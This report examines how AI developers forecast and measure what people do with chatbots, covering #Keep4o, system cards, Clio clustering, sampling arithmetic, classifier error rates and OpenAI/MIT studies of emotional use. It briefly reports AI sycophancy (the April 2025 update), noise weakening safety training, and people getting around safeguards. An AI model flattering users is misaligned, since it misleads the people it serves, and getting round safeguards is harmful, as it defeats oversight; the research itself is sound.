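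Many people used GPT-4o for support. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed their posts and found that they had valued GPT-4o as a steady companion that did not judge them. One called it their "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid". The posts do not show, though, whether these people would otherwise have seen a therapist, talked to a friend or done neither. Scarcity plausibly explains much of this use, but the protest is only indirect evidence for that.

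Once one person has found a use, others can copy it. In November 2025, the programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an agent that manages calendars, summarises emails and sends reminders. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) notes that Steinberger built it alone. It runs on language models from other companies, which had no part in its design. It attracted little attention until late January 2026, when someone posted about it on Hacker News, a technology forum. *Agents Unleashed* reports that people were soon searching for it on Google more often than for Claude Code.

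Codex spread through OpenAI in a similar way. In January 2026, the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of the text that AI tools generated for them, and within another month about 75%. Johnston and colleagues note that the later departments switched much faster than the engineers had. The company was running training sessions at the time, and the engineers had already worked out what the tool was good for. Among Codex users more generally, 26.6% used "skills", which are saved instructions that one person can write for a complicated task and others can reuse.

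Doctors are much worse than AI users at spreading their discoveries. Von Hippel and DeMonaco found in *Market Failure in the Diffusion of Clinician Developed Innovations* that clinicians who discover a new use for a drug typically do little to promote it, because they gain almost nothing when other doctors adopt it. An AI user can share a prompt in seconds and may get some attention online for it. An AI developer might have only weeks to notice that people are using its product differently, compared with years for a drug company.

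### What OpenAI expected people to do with GPT-3

OpenAI's early focus on influence operations came from research. The company had studied the malicious use of AI since 2018, and it explained in its March 2022 review that it first designed its rules and detection systems around risks that its own and outside research had identified. These included political disinformation and malware generated by Codex, an early code-writing model that shares its name with the later agent. OpenAI then found medical spam and racist roleplay, which had featured less prominently in its risk assessments, and adjusted its detection to the cases it was finding.

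Outside experts had also worried about influence operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3 on several kinds of disinformation and found that it was best at short text. Given a set of tweets that denied climate change, it wrote convincing new ones. It was worse at imitating a particular newspaper's articles, and a program built to recognise newspaper styles identified only 52% of its *New York Times* imitations.

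OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's output therefore restricted long passages, which the model wrote badly, but not the short ones it wrote well. Spam and roleplay also work well in short passages, so the cap did not stop them. This may be why it had so little effect on violations.

Because OpenAI guessed wrong, it had no clear policy on some kinds of misuse and took longer to deal with them. It had also thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project at first, so it removed less of the toxic material from the training data than it might have for a product. Existing safety benchmarks were of limited help because they often did not cover kinds of output that OpenAI had linked to misuse, such as erotic content.

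OpenAI may still have been right to put political disinformation first. The review gave no figures for each type of misuse, so outsiders cannot compare them. The rules may have deterred some propagandists, and others may have escaped detection because they try to look like ordinary users, while spammers send as much as they can. A single successful influence operation could also do more harm than a great deal of spam. But OpenAI underestimated how much other misuse would occur and had not prepared well for it.

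The company's list of concerns soon changed. Three months after the review, OpenAI and two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint principles in *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They told developers to prohibit material harm and gave spam as the first example. The three companies expected to revise the principles significantly because the commercial uses of language models were still new.

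### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI had more experience by the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It recruited more than 50 outside experts to test the model and published a system card as part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card covers twelve areas of risk, including hallucination, cybersecurity, weapons, privacy, influence operations and effects on the economy, but not emotional reliance. The closest area is "overreliance", which OpenAI defined as trusting the model too much, so that people miss its mistakes or lose skills. A student who copies a wrong answer fits that definition better than a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night.

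Some of the card's less prominent remarks were more accurate. In a footnote, OpenAI described sycophancy as a model's tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, and warned that it can get worse as models grow. OpenAI also advised outside developers who built products on GPT-4 to consider how changes in a model's style, tone or apparent personality might affect users. Two years later, OpenAI's own changes to ChatGPT's personality caused trouble, first with the sycophantic update of April 2025 and again that August, when it replaced GPT-4o.

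The card was also right that people would connect models to other tools. One tester gave GPT-4 a literature search tool, a chemistry database, a chemical synthesis planner and a way to check what suppliers sold. GPT-4 then found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with a dangerous compound. By 2026, millions of people were using agents with tools, mostly for programming and office work. The chemical risk remained, but losing files was a more likely harm for a typical user.

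OpenAI's choice of testers may explain some of these gaps. It looked for expertise in risks that people had already observed and in areas where user interest was growing. The main fields it listed ranged from nuclear risk to law, education and healthcare, but did not include psychology. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that this selection probably favoured risks already on the minds of academics and AI companies. According to the card, OpenAI also dealt with some uses by simply forbidding them, and its policies at the time prohibited using its models to offer legal or health advice. Such a rule may deter a company that wants to sell this advice, but it is unlikely to stop someone from describing their symptoms to a chatbot.

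OpenAI had widened its search for risks by August 2024, when it published the GPT-4o system card. It used more than 100 outside testers, some with a background in psychology, and asked them to look at the risk that people would treat the model as human. The card has a section on emotional reliance, so OpenAI had clearly considered that risk. But it responded very differently to this risk than to others in the card.

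| Risk described in the GPT-4o card | What OpenAI reported doing about it |
|---|---|
| The model speaks in an unauthorised voice | Allowed only preset voices, and built a classifier that caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests |
| The model identifies a person from their voice | Trained it to refuse, which raised correct refusals from 83% to 98% |
| The model guesses traits such as intelligence from a voice | Trained it to refuse or hedge, which raised accuracy from 60% to 84% |
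| The model reproduces copyrighted music | Added filters, and told the model not to sing during the limited first trial |
| Users become emotionally reliant on the model | Said that it intended to study the risk further |

OpenAI considered the testers' affectionate remarks harmless in themselves, but wrote that more research was needed, over longer periods and with more varied users. It discussed the subject under broad effects on society, alongside health and scientific research, rather than in its list of risks that had specific countermeasures.

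OpenAI did study political influence thoroughly. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in the United States to find out whether GPT-4o's voice could change their political opinions. Audio clips of the model had 78% of the effect of clips of a human speaker, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. Four years after releasing GPT-3, the company therefore knew a good deal about how a short conversation with GPT-4o affected someone's politics, but it had no comparable measurement of how months of conversation affected their personal life.

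The #Keep4o protest a year later confirmed that some people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o. The protesters had chosen to campaign for the model, so their posts can't be used to estimate how common such attachment was. OpenAI seems to have been right about the attachment but only partly right about its cause. It had written mainly about the voice, but in the quoted posts the protesters mourn a personality, which people can encounter in text alone. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes, people do not need human-like cues such as a voice or a face to respond in this way. If OpenAI had studied only people who used the voice feature, it might have missed many others who became attached.

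### Was it foreseeable that people would confide in chatbots?

In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for patterns in what people typed and turned their words into questions, without understanding the subject. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. It disturbed him that people so readily believed ELIZA understood them, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he argued that people should never let computers make important decisions.

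Other companies built on the same tendency. In 1991, Creative Labs released Dr. Sbaitso, a talking program that played a psychologist and came with the company's sound cards. Replika, an AI companion app, launched in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

By 2022, developers had good reason to expect that some people would tell a chatbot about their private lives, but earlier chatbots were less useful for predicting how many. ELIZA was a research program with few users, and Dr. Sbaitso was mostly a demo for a sound card. People who downloaded Replika were looking for a companion, whereas most people probably first tried ChatGPT for something else. OpenAI could reasonably have believed that people who wanted an artificial friend would use a companion app.

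There were also good reasons to doubt this. Unlike ELIZA, which could not give advice, ChatGPT could discuss almost any problem in detail. It also reached people who would never have downloaded a companion app. Someone who already used it for work could mention problems with her manager and then with her husband without opening another program.

OpenAI probably could not have predicted in 2022 exactly what share of conversations would be personal, but it could have measured that share after release. By August 2024, its own testers had also shown signs of attachment during a short trial. After that, a lack of foresight cannot explain why OpenAI did not give emotional reliance and personal advice a larger place in its safety work until 2025.

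### Do developers fail to imagine risks, or to rank them?

OpenAI's record suggests that developers usually think of the important risks but prioritize them wrongly. The company knew that GPT-3 could write short posts, described sycophancy two years before it had to withdraw a sycophantic model, and wrote about emotional reliance a year before the #Keep4o protest. Anthropic, in contrast, did not expect people to use Claude Code for taxes and tomato plants. This looks more like a failure of imagination, and most of the unexpected uses were welcome. If OpenAI's pattern is general, developers would gain more from acting on the risks they have already listed than from listing more.

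But system cards are biased evidence on this question. They list the risks that a developer thought of, so comparing a card with later events easily reveals risks that the developer named and then neglected. Risks that nobody imagined do not appear in the card. OpenAI said that it had not anticipated some of the misuse of GPT-3, and this is known only because the company chose to disclose it.

If a warning is vague enough, readers can also credit it with predicting almost anything. "Overreliance" could cover a lawyer who cites an invented case, a student who stops learning to write, and a person who cannot make a decision without asking a chatbot. OpenAI had the first two in mind far more than the third. It mentioned sycophancy in a footnote in 2023, but whether that counts as foreseeing the problem is debatable.

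A developer could also reply that the right order of priorities is obvious only now. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The GPT-4o card contains several other warnings that have attracted much less attention. Background noise seemed to weaken the model's safety training, the model sometimes spoke foreign languages with a non-native accent, and testers worried that conspiracy theories would be more persuasive when spoken aloud. A reader in August 2024 could not have been sure that emotional reliance would matter more than any of these. OpenAI also had limited staff, and every new priority would have taken people away from other work.

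This is a good answer to the criticism that OpenAI should have put emotional reliance at the top of its list, but a much weaker one to the complaint that it released GPT-4o without a way to measure the problem. Few people would have ranked emotional reliance above biological weapons in 2024, and many still would not. But OpenAI had already observed signs of attachment and written that they needed study over longer periods. Even without knowing how things would turn out, it could see that the risk, in a product for millions of people, needed at least a measurement and someone responsible for it.

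Developers could make hindsight less of a problem by writing down their forecasts. OpenAI did this for a different question before releasing GPT-4. It recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the race between AI developers. They predicted that a further delay of six months and a quieter announcement would both slow the race.

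A developer could use the same method for use cases. Before each release, it could record what share of conversations it expects to involve coding, health, personal advice and so on, and how much harm each use might cause. A few months later, it could compare these estimates with what people had done. This would show whether the developer had failed to imagine a common use, or had listed it but greatly underestimated its share or harm.

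## How do developers find out what people do with their systems?

To check such forecasts, a developer must measure what people did, but there are far too many conversations for its staff to read. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. Many messages also contain medical details, company secrets or other things that users would not want the developer's staff to see. Developers therefore rely on usage analysis, in which language models sort large samples of conversations by what people were doing in them.

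### How Clio sorts conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. Suppose someone asks Claude whether to accept an offer in a divorce settlement. Clio processes the conversation, along with perhaps a million others, in five steps:

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. The program computes some facets directly, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private information. Here the answer might be "advise on a divorce settlement".
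2. **Cluster the answers.** A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together. An algorithm then divides the answers into groups.
3. **Describe the clusters.** Claude reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. **Remove small or identifying clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the remaining summaries and deletes those that still contain private information.
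5. **Arrange the rest.** Clio sorts thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

The clustering algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the embeddings and tries to make the total squared distance from each embedding to its nearest centre as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of answer i, and μ(i) is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm assigns every answer to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Nobody has to name the groups in advance, but somebody has to choose k, the number of centres. With too few centres, the algorithm would merge a small group of divorce questions into a larger one about legal problems.

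Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than ones generated to fit a category, so 94% may be close to the best case. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Clio is cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

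Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes much the same process. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. The tool clusters the answers to open-ended questions and counts the answers to multiple-choice ones.

### Why clustering can find a use that nobody searched for

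A classifier sorts conversations into categories chosen in advance. Chatterji and colleagues used one with 24 categories, such as translation, computer programming, and relationships and personal reflection. If many people began asking ChatGPT to interpret their dreams, this classifier would have to put their messages in an existing category, such as personal reflection or "other". OpenAI might notice that the category had grown, but would not know why.

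Clustering can find unanticipated uses because it groups similar conversations before anyone has named what they have in common. In a sample of one million Claude conversations, Clio produced one cluster about interpreting dreams and altered states of consciousness, one in which people had Claude run tabletop role-playing games, and one about traffic flow. An analyst writing a list of categories would be unlikely to think of all three.

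Clusters can also reveal misuse that looks innocent in any single conversation. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. The company also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it knew its tests could not cover every risk. It used the results to revise its safety measures.

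Clio has weaker privacy protections when Anthropic uses it for safety. The company keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy audit, and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. This is a substantial exception, but without it Clio would discard a cluster of only a handful of abusive accounts.

The analyst's question still determines what clustering can find. If the question is what task the user wanted done, a request for help with a letter to an estranged daughter may be grouped with other letters. A badly worded question can also produce a false pattern. Anthropic gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running, where Claude might infer that a person who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if the question is what Claude did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation unless it can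 answer "nothing notable".

Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions tend to overstate harm, partly because its prompt encourages Claude to name harms clearly. For example, a description may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Running the tool twice on the same data also produces different clusters, and about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, although the tool assigns each to only one. For these reasons, Anthropic recommends using classifiers to measure prevalence and clusters to understand what a category contains. A developer looking for unanticipated uses would therefore need to discover a use through clusters and then build a classifier to count it.

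### What the largest studies found

Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a small version of GPT-5 classified each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most of this rise came from changes among existing users, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson had traced most of the change in Copilot to new users.

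Practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77% of conversations. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, described self-expression as a "niche" activity. But 1.9% of 2.6 billion daily messages is about 50 million, which is too many for a safety team to ignore, even if a product manager might reasonably ignore such a small share.

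Anthropic publishes its own usage figures in a series called the Economic Index. Earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, but the latest (Anthropic, 2026) samples usage continuously and can track it by the hour. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, a peak that a one-week sample from February would have missed.

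The same report classified what Claude produced in each conversation. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Anthropic introduced this measure partly because agents now work for hours on a single request, so the subject of a chat no longer captures everything people do. Anthropic separately analyzed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people.

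Developers chose the questions in these studies. In August 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a pilot in which outsiders chose them. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received only clusters and counts, not the conversations themselves.

The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. People were most likely to bring it to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. If the finding is right, developers may have known about these uses but underestimated how serious they were. However, the finding depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as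 consequential. Anthropic's published accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations, so they don't show whether such judgements are accurate.

In the Oxford group's early results, warmth in Claude's answers is correlated with positive feelings in users, but the correlation does not show which causes which. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

The pilot also showed how hard it is to study conversations that nobody is allowed to read. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected faulty wording had distorted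 them. It also removed or redacted less than 5% of the clusters in each study, including descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards.

Researchers can avoid depending on a developer by asking users for their conversations. Cheng and colleagues did this with 52 people for their study of chatbots as oracles, and Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* did it with 65,689 adults in the United States, analysing 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects, based on the user's side of it. Health came first, ahead of work and making images. The sample's main weakness is that people who agree to share a year of conversations may be less private than others, or may have less to hide.

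### How definitions change the results

The Rutgers project found that health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. The share rose to 22% when the project used a classifier to check every conversation for health content, including emotional support.

Emotional support accounts for only part of this difference. It makes up 20% of the broader group of health conversations, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Without it, the broader figure would still be about 17.6%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from conversations in which health matters but is not the main subject, such as a request for a letter asking an employer for sick leave.

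The 4.4% figure is more than twice the 1.9% that Chatterji and colleagues found for relationships and personal reflection. The two are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of conversations among an American panel and the second is a share of messages worldwide in an earlier period. The categories also differ. In OpenAI's list, a question about how to tell a husband that the marriage is over could count as "how-to advice", which made up 8.5% of messages, or as help with personal writing. A developer checking whether personal advice had become a major use could therefore get a reassuring or a worrying answer, depending on how it categorized such questions.

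The politics category has a similar problem. Rutgers University puts politics, government or law in 7.8% of ChatGPT conversations, but 53% of these concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, so the total overstates how often people discuss elections. A team worried about political persuasion and a team worried about bad legal advice would need to split this category differently.

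Two methods can produce similar totals while picking out different conversations. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) looked for fiction in about 573,000 English-language WildChat conversations. A search for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" returned 35% of them, and a language model given a detailed definition of fiction identified 34%, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. The keyword search included requests for computer scripts and missed stories that people had asked for in other words. Gupta and colleagues checked the model against their own reading of 300 conversations and found that 97% of those it labelled as fiction were fiction, which is a good reason to prefer the model's figure.

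### Shares of conversations and shares of users

A third of the conversations in that dataset involved fiction, but 2% of the users who generated fiction accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. The share of conversations is therefore a poor guide to the share of people writing fiction. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. They could only estimate who the users were from internet addresses and similar prompts, but errors in those estimates are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

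Some of these users asked for almost the same story again and again, sometimes for months. One had more than 30 similar conversations about a news editor who travels back in time to stop her parents' forced marriage. Gupta and colleagues call these users "infinite story demanders". They found the pattern by grouping similar prompts from the same user. In a random sample of single conversations, each prompt would have looked like an ordinary creative writing request.

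Many people ask AI systems about health, even though the topic makes up a small share of messages. *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, from Becker's Hospital Review, cites OpenAI figures showing that just over 5% of messages are about healthcare, but one in four regular users asks about it each week. In the Rutgers panel, 49% of people had at least one conversation during the year in which health was a main or secondary subject.

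Even conversations about health are less evenly spread than they appear, since about half of the panel's members had none. Members averaged about 52 conversations each. If everyone had had exactly 52, and each conversation had a 10.2% chance of being about health, fewer than one person in 200 would have had none about health. Some people probably used ChatGPT only a few times, while others asked about health far more often than average.

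The right measure of use depends on the harm. If a single wrong answer about a drug could injure someone, the developer should count the conversations in which people ask about drugs. For emotional reliance, it needs to know how many people are affected and how much each one uses the system, because ten thousand conversations could come from ten thousand people who each sought comfort once or from a hundred people who rely on the chatbot every day.

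### How large a sample does a rare use require?

Suppose that a use occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations. If p is its prevalence and a developer draws n conversations at random, the probability of seeing at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make this probability 95%, the developer needs (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a use appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Each group in Anthropic's pilot had about 250,000 conversations, which would give a 92% chance. OpenAI's sample of 1.1 million would contain about 11 cases on average.

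A use that occurs once in 100,000 messages can still matter, since at that rate there would have been about 26,000 cases a day on ChatGPT in June 2025. Looking for it is inexpensive, because analyzing 300,000 conversations at Clio's price would cost less than $150.

But including a case in the sample is much easier than noticing it. One conversation does not form a cluster, and a tool that protects privacy would discard it anyway. If the tool required at least 100 conversations per cluster, the developer would need a sample of ten million conversations to expect that many cases. Even then, k-means might scatter them among larger clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

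### Why most flags for a rare use are wrong

Once a developer knows what it is looking for, it can build a classifier to search every conversation. It can judge the classifier by its sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other conversations it doesn't flag.

Suppose that a use has a prevalence of 0.15% of conversations, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 conversations there are 150 real cases, and the classifier flags 135 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850 conversations, or about 999. Only 135 of the 1,134 flags are correct, which is about 12%. The same classifier does much better when the use is common:

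| Prevalence (share of conversations) | Correct flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.15% | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| 0.001% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A developer that simply reported the share of flagged conversations would put the prevalence at 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

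prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.01134 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.15%. But a small error in the assumed specificity changes the result a lot. If the developer believed the specificity was 99% and it were actually 98.9%, the estimate would be 0.26%, nearly double. Measuring specificity that precisely takes many thousands of carefully labelled conversations, far more than the few hundred that researchers usually read.

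Human review of the flagged conversations would help, but reviewers would read about seven unrelated private conversations for every real case. A second classifier could reduce this number. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 92% of the conversations flagged by both would be real cases. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because two language models are likely to misunderstand some of the same conversations.

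Error rates also vary with the form a use takes. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's separate ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they raised false alarms about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A developer that measured its classifier's sensitivity only on familiar examples would probably overestimate how well it recognised new variations.

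### Surveys, interviews and complaints

Conversations show what people ask for, but often not why. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked people directly in a survey for the Pew Research Center. Some used chatbots to help diagnose themselves, while others wanted to understand information that a doctor had given them. A developer might see the same question about a blood test from both groups, but the people diagnosing themselves may have no doctor to correct a mistake.

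Surveys can also cover every chatbot a person uses, which no single developer can do. But people forget, misjudge or conceal what they do. Nearly all the people who used chatbots for health told Kikuchi and colleagues that the information was helpful, but a patient may find an answer helpful without knowing it is wrong.

Survey figures also depend on what counts as use. When the Pew Research Center breaks down chatbot use for health by age, race and income, it counts anyone who ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. Someone who asked about vitamins once therefore counts the same as someone who asks about symptoms every day.

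Anthropic has tried to combine what people report with what they do by linking the survey answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions for the Economic Index. The respondents were fairly regular users, only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so the results describe a particular group. A similar survey about wellbeing could still help a developer learn whether people who often ask for personal advice are doing better or worse.

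Interviews leave more room for unexpected answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to speak to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week in December 2025. One Israeli lawyer used AI to review contracts and worried about losing the ability to read them without help. Usage analysis would have classified the lawyer's conversations as contract review and missed the worry.

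Developers who look only at how often each use occurs may miss which uses matter most to people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes an analysis of 207,049 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions, but surveyed scientists considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

Support tickets and complaints can reveal a problem within hours. They work best for failures the user can see, such as Cowork deleting files, and work badly when a wrong answer looks right. In the Rutgers panel, only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers, and users asked for evidence in 0.22%. If people react so rarely, a developer can conclude very little from an absence of complaints.

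People post about uses they find striking, so public posts tend to overstate how common those uses are. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 1.9% with an analysis of Reddit, Quora and online articles that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Their sample is much better evidence of how common this use is, but the posts were still a useful sign that some people cared about it a great deal.

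Journalists can find users whom a developer's categories leave out. Gupta and colleagues note that reporters have covered romantic and sexual relationships with chatbots extensively, while recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, and they suspect that the companies are not being entirely open. The criticism fits OpenAI's list of 24 categories, none of which covers erotic content. It is less fair to Anthropic's work on Clio, which described clusters of sexually explicit role-play, though under abuse and safety rather than ordinary use.

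Incident databases gather reports of harm from many developers' systems. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on news coverage. A developer can use it to learn about a harm from a competitor's product before its own product causes the same harm. It can also search conversations with its own system for similar cases and count them.

These databases cannot show how common a harm is. Ten reports might represent ten cases or ten thousand, and a sudden increase might only reflect new interest from journalists. Drug regulators have the same problem with doctors' voluntary reports of side effects, which they treat as a reason to investigate rather than a measure of risk. Incident reports are most valuable for rare, serious harms, which Clio's clusters are likely to miss.

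### What developers cannot see

Privacy rules limit usage analysis even when a developer has the data. Before Anthropic published the results of its pilot, it asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from those results. They identified nobody in two weeks, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will protect people better but hide more of the small clusters in which a new use first appears.

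Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each outside study and does not yet let researchers follow people over time. This makes it harder to identify anyone but prevents researchers from seeing a habit develop, since a person's two-hundredth conversation about loneliness may look much like the first. OpenAI and MIT had to recruit participants and follow them for weeks to study emotional use of ChatGPT.

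Developers leave some users and conversations out of their studies. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, users who had not logged in, banned accounts, deleted conversations, and people who had opted out of having their data used for training. Most of these choices had good privacy reasons. But children are among the people safety teams would most want to know about, and people may be especially likely to delete conversations about an affair or suicidal thoughts. These exclusions could easily make the published share of personal conversations too low.

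Developers also see less of how business customers use their systems. The ChatGPT study covered only consumer plans, and Anthropic's pilot excluded business plans and companies that build products on Claude through its programming interface, or API. The Economic Index includes totals for API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic. The company also examines some of that traffic in safety investigations, but not for certain trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. If one of those organisations put Claude in a service for patients, Anthropic would depend on that organisation to notice if patients asked for something unexpected.

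Developers also see only the conversation, not what happens afterwards. A user who asks whether to confront a brother may follow the advice, ignore it, or ask another chatbot. Someone who wants help with something harmful can split the task among several companies' models, so that each developer sees only a part that looks harmless.

Developers of open-weight models may not see any of their users' conversations, because people can use the models and build them into other products without sending any back. Developers can still count downloads, read public forums, survey users and look for modified versions that people have published. But these methods would not reliably reveal, for example, that thousands of people had begun to confide in a model every night.

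## What happened when people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice?

OpenAI studied emotional conversations with ChatGPT before it made personal advice a safety priority. In March 2025, six weeks before the company's statement about personal advice, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of "affective use", in which people engage emotionally with the chatbot. One analysed real conversations, and the other was a randomised trial.

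### What OpenAI knew in March 2025

For the first study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers, each of which asked a language model a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers looked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence, and self-esteem issues. The other twenty looked for more specific signs and ran only if a related broad classifier had found something. The program made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without anyone having to read them.

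In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Their main analysis covered only Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to the model and hear it reply. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

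Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Most almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. They could not tell whether the chatbot or something in these people's lives had caused the rise.

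In a November 2024 survey of 4,076 voice users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. But both power users and other users seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress. OpenAI therefore had some warning, nine months before it replaced GPT-4o, that people might be upset.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people,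 emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

People who discussed personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Both differences faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Voice users did slightly better than text users on loneliness, dependence and problematic use, but this advantage also disappeared with heavy use.

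Time spent with the chatbot predicted people's outcomes more consistently than the topic did. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to nearly 28. Those who spent more time were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. However, people chose how much extra time to spend, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as much as a cause.

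The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across all participants, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that the holidays or the season could explain both changes. The dropout rate was also high, and the people who left may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

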